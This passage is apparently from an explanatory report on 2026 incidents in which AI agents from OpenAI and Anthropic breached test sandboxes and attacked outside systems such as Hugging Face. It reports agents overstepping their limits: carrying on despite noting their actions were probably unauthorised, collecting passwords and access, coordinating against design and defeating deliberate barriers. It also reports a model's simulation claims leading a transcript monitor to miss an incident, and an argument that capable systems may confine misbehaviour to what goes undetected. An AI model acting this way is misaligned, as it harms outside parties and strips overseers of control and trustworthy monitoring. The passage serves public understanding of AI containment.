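Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack. California's and New York's laws require companies to report only incidents that risk a catastrophe. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version legislators originally passed would have covered the attack.

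### Why so many cases came at once

The break-ins were real, but much of the cluster of disclosures between July and September came from companies looking harder for incidents rather than from a sudden change in how models behaved. Anthropic's incidents had begun in January, and it found them only after OpenAI's announcement led it to search. An OpenAI employee told Booth that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

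Companies also decide which incidents outsiders see. Of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

### Warnings or ordinary security failures?

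OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Nobody had told its agents to attack an outside company, and some wrote that this was probably unauthorised, then carried on. They shared discoveries and divided the work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if a company couldn't contain this one.

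Some of the behaviour also partly resembles the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described a model trying to preserve itself, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task.

Sceptics see a more familiar problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of high-risk systems, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's wasn't truly sealed because it was connected to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically cut such connections. The security expert Marcus Hutchins complained to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first statement was publicity first and an apology second. Even an embarrassing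 story can benefit an AI company if it is about how powerful the company's models are.

Better security would probably have prevented most of these incidents, as sceptics argue. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. If the monitoring system OpenAI had in place by late August had been running in July, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. We therefore can't tell from these incidents how often a released product would do the same thing.

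But poor security explains how the models reached other people's computers better than it explains what they did there. This matters most for Mythos 5. The open connection was a mistake by Anthropic and its partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reasonably pointed out that the model hadn't decided to break out. Yet it kept attacking in replays that made the danger clearer, and a firewall wouldn't fix that behavior. OpenAI's case is the stronger warning about containment, because its agents defeated barriers the company had deliberately put in place.

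Monitoring can only partly compensate for a badly behaved model. *The Law of Stop*, a 2026 legal article, argues that more capable systems may limit themselves to misbehaviour that nobody would detect, so fewer recorded incidents wouldn't necessarily mean less danger. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but its new system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.
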